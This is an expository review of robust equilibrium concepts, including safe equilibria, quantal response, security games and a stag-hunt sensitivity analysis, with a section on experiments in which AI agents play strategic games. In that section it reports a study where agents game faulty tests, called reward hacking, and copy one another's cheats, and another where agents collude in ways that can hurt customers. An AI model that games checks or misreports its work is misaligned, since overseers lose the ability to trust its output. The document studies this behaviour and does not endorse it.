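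Caution raised payoffs in these examples because it discouraged behavior that hurt others, such as shirking, free riding or crowding a road, which self-interested players were doing too much of. Caution does not always raise payoffs. In the stag hunt, it removes the best equilibrium once ε exceeds 0.25, and the hunters' payoffs fall from 4 to 3. Yet it improves the mixed equilibrium, where each hunter's average payoff rises from 3 to 3.34 at ε = 0.1. So even within one game, the effect depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise reach. Feik and colleagues leave for future work a full account of when caution helps.

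### Opponents who may be hostile

To model doubt about an opponent, *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) defines an equilibrium in which the opponent tries to minimise the player's payoff with probability ε and best-responds otherwise. Ganzfried notes that an opponent may seem irrational because they have a different model of the game or have calculated a different equilibrium, so the hostile behaviour need not represent real malice.

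Ganzfried's version of chicken pays both drivers 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Suppose only the second driver may be hostile, and a hostile driver always goes straight. The first driver should swerve if the second goes straight more than 10 percent of the time.

If ε is below 10 percent, there is a safe equilibrium in which the second driver, when rational, goes straight just often enough to bring their overall chance of going straight to 10 percent. The first driver then swerves 90 percent of the time, exactly as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and averages −0.1. If ε is above 10 percent, the first driver always swerves. A rational opponent knows this and takes advantage of it by always going straight, so the first driver gets −1. In a strategically robust equilibrium with ε above 0.1, both drivers are cautious, so both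 swerve and get 0.

In another of Ganzfried's games, a defender guards one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The defender's average payoffs against each attack, calculated from Ganzfried's payoff table, are as follows:

| Defender's strategy | Values of ε for which it is safe | Target 1 attacked | Target 2 attacked | Target 3 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Up to 0.314 | −3.06 | 0.40 | −0.68 |
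| In between | 0.314 to 0.569 | −1.77 | 0.10 | −1.77 |
| Security | 0.569 and above | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

All three average −0.96 against the attacker's Nash strategy, so the defender gives up nothing by playing the security strategy against it. But the defender's Nash strategy would do better against an attacker who always chose target 2 or always chose target 3.

Safe equilibria always exist, but finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. With more than two players, the definition also has to single out one player whom all the others might try to harm.

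### Risk aversion and uncertain payoffs

*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) also gives each player an imaginary adversary, but this one is penalized for departing from the opponents' actual strategies. The more risk-averse the player, the smaller the penalty. Players respond noisily, as in ordinary quantal response, and the result is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

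For example, suppose the partner hunts stag 90 percent of the time. Hunting stag pays 3.6 on average. With a standard penalty and a risk aversion of 1, it is worth only

−ln(0.9e⁻⁴ + 0.1) ≈ 2.15

to the hunter, who therefore leans towards hare. This penalty is infinite for actions that the opponents never use, so on its own it offers no protection against complete surprises. Adding noise helps, because noisy players use every action at least occasionally.

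These equilibria are attractive mainly because they can be much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that if players are noisy and risk-averse enough, ordinary no-regret learning finds such an equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and actions, whatever the payoffs. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) gives a learning algorithm that converges to such an equilibrium in two-player games with no final round. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the same kind of equilibrium to keep learning stable when players can only estimate the value of each situation.

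Mazumdar and colleagues also reproduced people's average behaviour in 13 matching pennies experiments to within 1 percent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each player has one parameter for noise and another for risk aversion, which gives four parameters to match two observed probabilities in each game.

Robust games, which Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed in 2006, deal with uncertainty about payoffs instead of behaviour. Each player best-responds to the others' strategies under the worst possible values of the unknown payoffs. If a stag might be worth anything from 2.5 to 4, a hunter with a reliable partner would still hunt hare, because a hare is worth 3. But if the stag is certainly worth 4, the hunter would hunt it, with no protection against a partner who doesn't turn up.

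### Patrols and human attackers

Security agencies have to guard against errors by attackers. Researchers model patrol scheduling as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport has used ARMOR, a system based on such a model, since 2007.

Suppose one patrol guards either target A or target B, and attacks on a guarded target fail. If an attack on A succeeds, the attacker gains 6 and the defender loses 2. If an attack on B succeeds, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 10. When the patrol spends 60 percent of its time at A, the attacker gains 2.4 on average from attacking either target. Under the standard assumption, an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is better for the defender. That target is A, so the defender loses only 0.8 on average. But even a tiny misjudgement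 could lead the attacker to choose B, and the defender would then lose 6 on average.

| Patrol's time at A | What the attacker loses by choosing B | Defender's loss if A is the target | Defender's loss if B is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 36% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 17% | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The last row is the security strategy. In the middle row, an attacker's mistake reduces the defender's payoff by no more than it reduces the attacker's. Pita, John and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called MATCH, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. According to *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), MATCH limits the defender's loss when the attacker departs from the optimal choice, and a parameter β sets how much the defender is willing to sacrifice.

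Moving patrols from A to B reduces the defender's average loss only if attackers choose B more than a sixth of the time. But attackers have more reason to avoid B when patrols spend more time there. With logit errors and λ = 1, they would choose B half the time in the first row but only about 9 percent of the time in the second, and the defender's average loss would fall from 3.4 to about 1.5.

Researchers tested such strategies on people who played the attacker. In the experiments described in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, participants saw how often the defender guarded each target and what both sides' rewards and penalties were. In tests published in 2009, participants saw only a limited number of patrols before choosing. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) reports that the most successful defender strategy assumed an "anchoring bias", under which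 people with little information lean towards treating the defender's options as equally likely. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) address both attackers' limited information and their imperfect choices in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*.

A defender can profit from anchoring, but relying on it is risky. Suppose attackers' beliefs lie halfway between the true schedule and an even split. If the patrol spends 70 percent of its time at A, these attackers believe it spends 60 percent there. If they still choose A, the defender loses only 0.6. An attacker who knew the true schedule would choose B, and the defender would lose 7.

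Later tests compared strategies that model the attacker with strategies that don't. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports that MATCH had outperformed the leading model-based method, which assumed quantal response. But the 2016 survey calls MATCH the best algorithm only "up to 2013". By then researchers had a newer model, in which attackers weigh several visible features of each target instead of calculating expected payoffs. How well the robust approach performs relative to model-based methods therefore depends on how good the available attacker model is.

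### Choosing how much protection to buy

The payoff a player loses by guarding against deviations depends on how often others actually deviate. In the stag hunt, a hunter who sets ε at 0.3 hunts hare. If the partner fails only 1 percent of the time, the hunter gives up an average of 0.96 per hunt. A hunter who sets ε at 0.05 keeps hunting stag and, if the partner fails 40 percent of the time, averages 2.4 instead of the 3 from hunting hare.

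None of these methods can determine the right level from the payoffs alone. Ganzfried suggests choosing ε from prior beliefs about the opponent or knowledge of the field, and would set it higher where lives are at stake. A rough guess is enough in the pedestrian game, where any ε from 0.11 to 0.65 leads to the same behaviour. In the inspection game, however, the employer goes from hardly ever inspecting to always inspecting as ε passes 0.5.

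Data on past deviations would help, but other players may respond to the protection. If pedestrians learn that vehicles always slow down, they may cross more often, and a crossing rate measured before the vehicles became cautious would be too low.

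## Experiments with AI agents as players and partners

How much protection a player needs depends on how the other players behave, and many of them may now be AI agents. Researchers have studied both agents that learned a game by playing against themselves and language models, which learned mostly from human writing.

### Agents trained against copies of themselves

Before language models, the strongest game-playing programs learned largely by self-play, playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em. That game is zero-sum, so a program close to equilibrium loses little to any opponent, however strangely they play.

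Cooperative games offer no such protection. In Overcooked, two cooks fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play scored well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Such games have many equilibria, and self-play settles on one of them. Suppose two cooks can pass each other in a corridor if both keep left or both keep right. An agent trained with a copy of itself might always keep left. It would then collide every time with a person who keeps right, even though it is playing its part of an exact equilibrium.

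Carroll and colleagues trained a model to imitate recorded human play, then trained the agent with that model as its partner. The agent learned to respond to roughly human behaviour and did better with real people. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an Overcooked agent without human data, using a varied set of self-play partners that included unskilled early versions of those partners. It outscored an agent trained with a human model.

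Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and depend on alliances, raised the same problem. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues found that an agent trained purely by self-play used a strategy that did not fit with agents trained on human games. Their 2022 remedy penalised the agent for departing from human habits. In its simplest form, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

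h × exp(Q / c),

where h is how often people choose the action, Q is its expected payoff and c is the weight on staying close to human play. Suppose people choose one move 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the second is worth 1 point more. With c = 1, the agent chooses the second move 23 percent of the time, and with c = 0.2, 94 percent. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two agents of this kind ranked first and third. Later that year Meta's Cicero added a language model so that it could negotiate in words, and scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

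### How many steps ahead language models reason

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024, in 360 combinations of settings. The tests included the two-thirds guessing game, with 30 agents per combination. People's first guesses average about 37 and spread over several levels of reasoning, but each model size gave only one or two numbers. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. This is 100 × (2/3)², the highest guess left after two rounds of eliminating dominated guesses. A smaller model guessed about 1 when its weights were heavily compressed and about 39 when they were not, so compression can change a model's apparent depth of reasoning.

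In the other test, each member of a four-player group received 20 tokens per round and could put some into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens for each one put in. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while those of models of every size rose slightly. When the instructions made clear which round was the last, the largest model still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature setting. Teo concludes that these models recall a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and do not update it during play.

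The steady contributions are weak evidence for this, because four copies of one model have no free rider among them to react to. When told the others' average contribution, the largest model did respond, giving 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, about as much as people do. Its failure to defect in the last round is stronger evidence.

Newer models have made these results outdated. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models do defect in the last round. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B at up to ten steps of reasoning. It altered familiar games so that the models could not simply recall the published answer.

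In one of these games, two players each claim between 1 and 20 points. If the claims add up to 20 or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise the lower claimant gets 80 percent of their claim and the other gets nothing. A level-0 player claims 20, a level-1 player 19, a level-2 player 18 and so on. When told the opponent's level, three of the models made exactly the right claim 83 to 88 percent of the time. Sonnet did so 49 percent of the time, mostly because it stopped one step short. But when the models had to work out the level from 30 of the opponent's past choices, none was right more than 2.5 percent of the time.

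This failure may be partly an artefact of the scoring. The past choices include random errors, but the study counts a claim as right only if it is the best response to an opponent who makes none. Even at the lowest noise level, the formula that generated the records has a level-5 opponent claim 15 only about 49 percent of the time, and most of its other claims are lower. The "right" answer of 14 then earns about 5.5 points on average, while a claim of 12 earns about 8.4. A model that responded well to the record would therefore get no credit. In another game, where errors change the best response less, the models were right 80 to 90 percent of the time when given the same kind of record.

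### Comparisons with human play

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, compared fifteen studies of language models and people in strategic games. These are some of the findings:

| Game | Models | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | GPT-3.5 | Cooperated 65% of the time, people 37% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 100 rounds | GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 | First two more cooperative, Llama 3 less |
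| Dividing money with a passive partner | GPT-3.5 | Shared more fairly |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match but prefer different options) | GPT-4 and others | Coordinated worse |
| Two-thirds guessing game | Several | Closer to the equilibrium of 0 |
| Market forecasting | Not named | Varied less from one another |

Teo's summary is that models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, cooperating more means being further from equilibrium, so this summary would fit almost any result. It is also hard to reconcile with Teo's proposed explanation that models recall the textbook solution while people fall short of it. That could explain the guessing game, but a model that recalled the textbook solution to a one-round prisoner's dilemma would defect.

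The studies are also hard to combine. Teo could extract few comparable effect sizes, two studies had no human players, and one measured how people respond to models instead of how models play. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or models of similar age, which are now several generations old.

### Estimates of precision

One way to summarise an agent's errors is to estimate λ, the precision parameter in quantal response equilibrium. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) estimated λ for a bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, as part of a set of 1,855 games among seven models. Each player has a secret number from 1 to 6 and announces a number at least as high. A higher announcement can win points, but a player caught bluffing loses 4. The estimates were 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.62 for DeepSeek V3, 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.85 for Gemini 2.0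 Flash and 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn against comparing these figures with human estimates. λ depends on the units of payoff, so measuring payoffs in cents instead of dollars divides it by 100. It also depends on temperature, which affects how random a model's choices are, much as λ does. The payoffs in their formula came from a simplified version of the game, not the one the models played.

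Comparing values of λ can be misleading, as *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) illustrates. In that study, six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, sorted themselves into groups to answer questions. Their choices became nearly random when two groups differed in value by less than a threshold ε, which was 0.14 for Claude, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama. Guo and colleagues convert this to λ = 1/ε, or about 6.7 for GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 look more than twelve times as precise as Claude Haiku, whose λ is 0.53. But in their worked example, the better group is worth 0.10 per member and the worse one 0.02, so an agent with a λ of 6.7 would choose the better group only 63 percent of the time. If two options were 5 points apart, an agent with Haiku's λ would choose the better one 93 percent of the time.

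A high λ does not imply play close to equilibrium either. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ in the bluffing game, but in separate games against itself it bluffed only 8 percent of the time when its number was 3 or less, compared with two thirds of the time in the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated. With two plainer descriptions of the same game, its rate rose to 65 and 67 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent with all three descriptions. In the main set of games, a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response did.

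Some apparent errors came from the experimental setup rather than the models' choices. The first version of the study reported a λ for another model, Kimi K2. In 1,274 of its 1,280 turns in the bluffing game, Kimi K2 had used up its word limit before answering, and the software had silently recorded a default move. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the estimate.

### Failure to randomise

Some equilibria require players to randomise, which language models can struggle to do even when they have worked out the right probabilities. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) gave models a lopsided version of matching pennies. The models could calculate the right mixture but did not choose in those proportions. Under a different description of nearly the same game, the models mostly tried to outguess the opponent, and their choices became erratic.

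A model that works out the equilibrium mixture but then always chooses the same action can earn much less against an observant opponent. In the matching pennies game with a top payoff of 320, always choosing Top earns only 40 once the opponent notices and always chooses Right, compared with 75 in equilibrium.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested models in a game based on a Chinese story about choosing the order in which to race horses. Weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt. Stronger models randomised more, especially when told that random play was the equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, however, they stopped randomising and exploited their opponents' patterns. Exploiting a pattern is a best response if the opponent really is predictable, but not if it is only pretending to be. An agent that can run code could avoid predictable play by drawing a random number,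 as long as it recognises that it should.

Equilibrium in route choice requires drivers to spread out across roads, but individual drivers need not randomise. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, simulated daily route choices on three road networks. When language models decided for themselves how to change routes, traffic kept fluctuating and did not reliably approach equilibrium. Traffic settled close to equilibrium when the model judged only which routes had gone well and a fixed rule moved traffic towards those routes in ever smaller steps. So the models evaluated routes well enough but were bad at deciding how to change their choices in response.

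### How people respond to AI opponents

People also change their play when they face AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-person version of the two-thirds guessing game for a prize of £3. The students guessed 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium strategy, rose from 4 to 15 percent. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and splitting the prize.

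The evidence for a lower average is not strong. Students always faced the models after they had faced each other, so some may have understood the game better by then. Excluding the one session in which the human version of this game came first reduces the difference in averages from 6 to 4, and it is no longer statistically significant.

The students also overestimated their opponents, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which both guessed 50. This mistake did not reduce their winnings, since any guess below 50 would have won the whole prize. Expecting low guesses is more reasonable with later models, which averaged about 18 in a 2025 experiment that Teo cites.

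### How cheating spreads among agents

An agent's deviation can also change what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited agents from tailoring their code to particular tests and required them to report any task they could not complete. Cheating was defined as tailoring code to pass the faulty test.

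Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to stay honest. Among the other agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On another, no agent copied the planted cheater, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

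The comparison between neighbours does not prove copying by itself, because agents that run the same model on the same problem may cheat for the same reason. Vaid's other experiments are more convincing, because they varied what agents saw. With a single cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record, cheating rose as follows:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
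| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Catching cheats only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings reduced cheating more when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one honest agent posted a warning and 2 after two did.

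An agent that copies a cheat may be acting rationally, since cheating may be a best response if its payoff depends on passing the tests, and seeing another agent's cheat accepted is evidence that it works. The experiments do show that agents' deviations need not be independent. Suppose a project with seven agents can survive up to three cheaters. If each agent cheats independently 2 percent of the time, four or more cheat about 5 times in a million. If the first cheat instead gives each of the other six agents a 44 percent chance of cheating, four or more cheat about 7 percent of the time. A design that tolerates three players who behave arbitrarily is equally sound in both cases, but it is much more likely to face more than three in the second.

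### What the departures do to welfare

Most of these experiments recorded what agents chose but not how their choices affected everyone's payoffs. The guessing game cannot be used to measure effects on welfare, because the prize is the same whoever wins it. Vaid counted cheats but did not measure the damage they would do.

In the public goods game, each token in the pot costs its contributor 1 and returns 1.6 to the group. By the tenth round, people's contributions had fallen by about 8 tokens each, which lowered the average payoff by about 5 tokens per round. The Qwen models kept contributing, although each would have earned more by free riding, and this failure to best-respond raised welfare by avoiding the loss.

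Cooperation among agents can also hurt people outside the game. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that when language models were told to maximise their payoff over several rounds of a non-zero-sum game, they tended to maximise their total payoff instead of playing the Nash equilibrium. In one of the games, agents choose how much to produce for a market. If they restrict output to raise their joint profit, customers can lose more than the agents gain, as in the earlier example of two cautious firms.

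*GT-HarmBench* (2026) measured welfare directly in scenarios based on standard games. The two models in a game both cooperated in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 77 percent of games of chicken, where mutual defection is catastrophic. In simple coordination games, models mostly chose whichever option was listed first. This bias produced fairly high welfare because both players made the same choice, but it would not help if they saw the options in different orders. More capable models did not consistently achieve higher welfare. This is unsurprising because competent agents that each serve their own user can produce poor results for the group, as Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*.

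Training or prompting agents to cooperate may not raise welfare either. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, before and after optimisation towards a social goal. In a stag hunt, welfare rose from 53 to 60 percent on the study's scale. In a trust game, welfare fell from 94 to 60 percent, even though the study's measure of cooperative behaviour rose from 13 to 100 percent.

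Guo and colleagues measured both stability and welfare, defined as the accuracy of the groups' answers. Teams of only Claude agents reached an arrangement that no agent preferred to leave in 81 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for teams that mixed all three models. But the mixed teams were more accurate, at 81 percent compared with 74 percent for the Claude teams, probably because their models had different strengths.

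## A sensitivity analysis worked through on one game

A sensitivity analysis varies an assumption until the conclusion changes. For an equilibrium, the assumption is how players err, and the analysis has six steps:

1. State what must survive.
2. List the kinds of deviation that are plausible in this setting.
3. Decide whether the other players adjust.
4. Vary the parameter of each model of deviation.
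5. Find the value at which the conclusion changes.
6. Compare that value with measured behaviour.

The stag hunt is small enough to do the whole analysis by hand. A hunter gets 4 for hunting stag with a partner, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare.

### Choosing the claim

Calling mutual stag hunting robust may mean that stag remains a best response, that a reliable hunter still earns at least 3, or that combined welfare stays above the 6 that two hare hunters get. Suppose one hunter always hunts stag, while the other hunts hare with probability f. The reliable hunter gets 4(1 − f) on average and the unreliable one gets 4 − f, so combined welfare is 8 − 5f. When f rises above 25 percent, the reliable hunter earns less than 3 on average and stag is no longer a best response. Welfare stays above 6 until f reaches 40 percent.

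The 40 percent limit holds only if the reliable hunter doesn't adjust. When f is 26 percent, hare pays that hunter 3 and stag pays 2.96, so the hunter switches to hare and gains 0.04. The unreliable partner still hunts stag 74 percent of the time, but now does so alone, and their payoff falls from 3.74 to 0.78. Welfare drops from 6.70 to 3.78. If the reliable hunter adjusts, the limit for welfare is therefore also 25 percent.

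The list of deviations should fit the setting. Hunters may have accidents, choose carelessly when little is at stake, or misjudge what their partner will do. Hunting hare is the worst thing a partner can do in this game, so the 25 percent limit also applies to the chance that the partner is malicious.

### Varying how precisely the hunters choose

Under logit quantal response, each hunter hunts stag with probability p when

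λ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (4p − 3).

This gives 3.66 for p = 90 percent, 3.59 for 92.5 percent and 3.68 for 95 percent. The minimum over all p above 75 percent is about 3.59, so no solution near mutual stag hunting exists below that value. Welfare at the minimum is about 7.3. The table gives the probability of hunting stag in each solution.

| λ | Mostly hare | Tipping point | Mostly stag | Welfare if mostly stag |
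|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None | None | – |
| 1 | 6% | None | None | – |
| 3.5 | 0% | None | None | – |
| 3.6 | 0% | 91.5% | 93.4% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0% | 86.7% | 97.2% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 0% | 82.9% | 99.2% | 7.9 |

*An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (Gavin, Cao and Paarporn, 2024) proved that coordination games with two strategies have one solution when λ is low and three when it is high. In the stag hunt, the middle solution is a tipping point. If λ is 4 and a run of bad luck lowers the probability of hunting stag from 97 to 90 percent, the probability recovers. If it drops to 85 percent, the hunters shift towards hare.

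A slide away from stag hunting can take many rounds to become obvious. Suppose λ is 3.5, both hunters start by always hunting stag, and in each round each responds to the other's latest probability of hunting stag. That probability is 94 percent after five rounds, 91 percent after ten and 85 percent after fifteen, but only 0.2 percent after nineteen. Someone who watched only the first ten rounds would probably conclude that cooperation was stable.

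The threshold also applies only when both hunters are equally precise. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) covers players with different levels of precision, where one player's threshold depends on the other's precision. In the stag hunt, if one hunter always best-responds, the other needs a λ of only about 1.1, which is enough to hunt stag 75 percent of the time.

### Starting from random play

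Another way to use the logit formula is to start at λ = 0, where both hunters choose at random, and follow the solution as λ rises. The probability of hunting stag falls from 50 percent to 28 percent at λ = 0.5 and 6 percent at λ = 1, and then approaches zero. The stag solutions that appear at λ = 3.59 are not connected to this path.

Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, concluded that such a path leads to the "risk-dominant" equilibrium in games with two players and two strategies. In the stag hunt, both players hunt hare in that equilibrium, because hare is the better choice against a partner who picks at random. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, found that quantal response does not always select the risk-dominant equilibrium in such games.

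The result for the stag hunt doesn't depend on the logit formula. A continuous path from 50 percent stag to mostly stag would have to pass through, say, 60 percent. At that point stag would have an expected payoff of 2.4 and hare 3, yet the hunters would be choosing stag more often than hare. This can't happen in any model where players choose better options more often.

Software can miss the other solutions. The logit program in Gambit, a widely used game theory package, computes only the path from random play. An analyst who ran it on the stag hunt would see the hunters move towards hare at every λ, but not the mostly-stag solutions.

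### Varying how deeply the hunters reason

If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 hunter expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so hunts hare. A level-2 hunter expects the partner to hunt hare and hunts hare too, as does every higher level. Players in a cognitive hierarchy also hunt hare. If the average level is 1.5, a level-2 hunter thinks the partner has a 40 percent chance of being at level 0, and so only a 20 percent chance of hunting stag.

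Since depth makes no difference here, the parameter to vary is q, the probability that a level-0 player hunts stag. A level-1 player expects 4q from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. When q is above 75 percent, players at every higher level hunt stag. An analyst might defend a high q by arguing that unreflective people go for the largest payoff in the table, the 4.

Suppose half the population chooses at random, and the other half know this and plan to hunt stag. A partner drawn from this population then hunts stag 75 percent of the time, which is just enough to make stag worthwhile. The stag equilibrium can therefore survive when half the population is random. A level-1 hunter would still abandon it, because they believe everyone else chooses at random and so expect a partner to hunt stag only 50 percent of the time.

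### Why the verdicts disagree

| Test | What varies | When mutual stag hunting survives |
|---|---|---|
| Trembling hand | Mistakes that shrink to zero | Always |
| Tolerance for failures of any kind | Partner's failure rate | Up to 25% |
| Logit, any mostly-stag solution | λ | From about 3.59 |
| Logit, path from random play | λ | Never |
| Level-k, random level 0 | Depth of reasoning | Never, from level 1 up |
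| Level-k, other kinds of level 0 | Level-0 probability of hunting stag | From 75% |

All of these results follow from one threshold. Stag is worth hunting only if the partner hunts it at least 75 percent of the time. The tests differ in how often hunters expect the partner not to hunt stag. In the trembling-hand test, they expect this almost never. Under level-k with a random level 0, level-1 hunters expect it 50 percent of the time, which is twice the highest rate at which stag is still worth hunting.

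The logit limit is stricter than 25 percent because one hunter's mistakes make another's more likely. At the threshold, each hunter fails only 7.5 percent of the time. If hunters failed at a fixed rate regardless of the stakes, there would be no feedback and the limit would be 25 percent.

The threshold of 3.59 therefore depends on the logit formula as well as on the game. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, call the logit form "somewhat arbitrary" and instead calculate the predictions of a family of noise models that treat players and strategies alike and make better options more likely to be chosen. Under these models, as in M equilibrium, hunters who behave alike may hunt stag up to 50 percent of the time or more than 75 percent of the time, but not at rates in between. An analyst can report these wider limits alongside the logit result to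 show how much the result depends on the formula.

### Comparison with measured play

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments and rescaled the payoffs to make them comparable. Three of the experiments included a game equivalent to the one here, with 110 people in eight sessions. On average, 60 percent of them hunted stag in the first round and 56 percent in the eighth.

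A failure rate of 44 percent is well above the limit of 25 percent. Against that population as a whole, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 2.24, compared with 3 for hunting hare. But the share of players hunting stag in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 100 percent across sessions. In a session where everyone hunts stag, stag is a best response and welfare per pair is 8.

The average therefore combines groups that behave very differently. Treating the 110 people as independent would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 47 to 65 percent for the share hunting stag. That interval would badly understate the uncertainty about what a new group will do, because people in the same session influence each other. The range across sessions is more informative.

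Tolerance still helps predict behaviour across games. Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which 70 people played 16 versions of the stag hunt in each round. By the last round, 9 percent hunted stag in the version that tolerates a failure rate of 9 percent, and 97 percent did in the version that tolerates 77 percent. But stag was not always the more common choice when its tolerance was above 50 percent. In one version with a tolerance of 53 percent, only 40 percent hunted stag.

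### Reporting a range instead of one fitted value

Researchers often summarise such data with a single fitted λ. In the stag hunt this can be very misleading, because no logit solution has between 50 and 75 percent of hunters choosing stag. If the observed share is 60 percent, the best fit is random choice, with λ = 0. If it is 64 percent, the best fit is the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which 75 percent hunt stag and λ is infinite, meaning there is no noise. The best fit switches at about 63 percent, so if the share is near that point, a few hunters choosing differently can move the estimate of λ from zero to infinity.

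The estimate of λ also depends on the estimation method. A common shortcut calculates the payoffs from the observed choices and then finds the λ that best explains each player's responses to them. With 64 percent hunting stag, stag pays 2.56, less than hare, yet most players choose it. The shortcut therefore gives λ = 0, while the full equilibrium calculation gives infinity.

This has happened with real data. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, applied both methods to a lopsided matching pennies experiment. For the last four of its 52 rounds, the equilibrium method gave an infinite λ and the shortcut gave zero. A report should therefore give the observed choices, the method, the range of λ that fits reasonably well, and the conclusions that hold across that range.

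### Payoff units and estimates from other games

Because λ depends on payoff units, the threshold of 3.59 would be 0.0359 if the analyst measured dollar payoffs in cents. Pechon-Elkins and Chun address this by also reporting λ multiplied by the average gap between a player's best and worst options, which has no units. At the threshold in the stag hunt, stag's payoff is about 0.7 higher than hare's, so the product is about 2.5.

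Removing the units doesn't make an estimate valid in another game. Bland and Turocy's equilibrium estimates for successive parts of the matching pennies experiment were 1.9, 1.6, 3.3 and infinity. If we rescale them so that both games have the same highest payoff, they become 0.52, 0.44, 0.92 and infinity. The three finite values predict that 27, 32 and 8 percent of hunters choose stag, far below the measured 56 to 60 percent. The infinite value allows any of the three Nash equilibria.

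Larger stakes may not increase precision in the way a fixed λ implies. Doubling every payoff in the stag hunt would halve the threshold to 1.8 without changing the 25 percent tolerance. But *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports that raising the reward for best-responding did not change how often people made each choice when the options' relative riskiness stayed the same.

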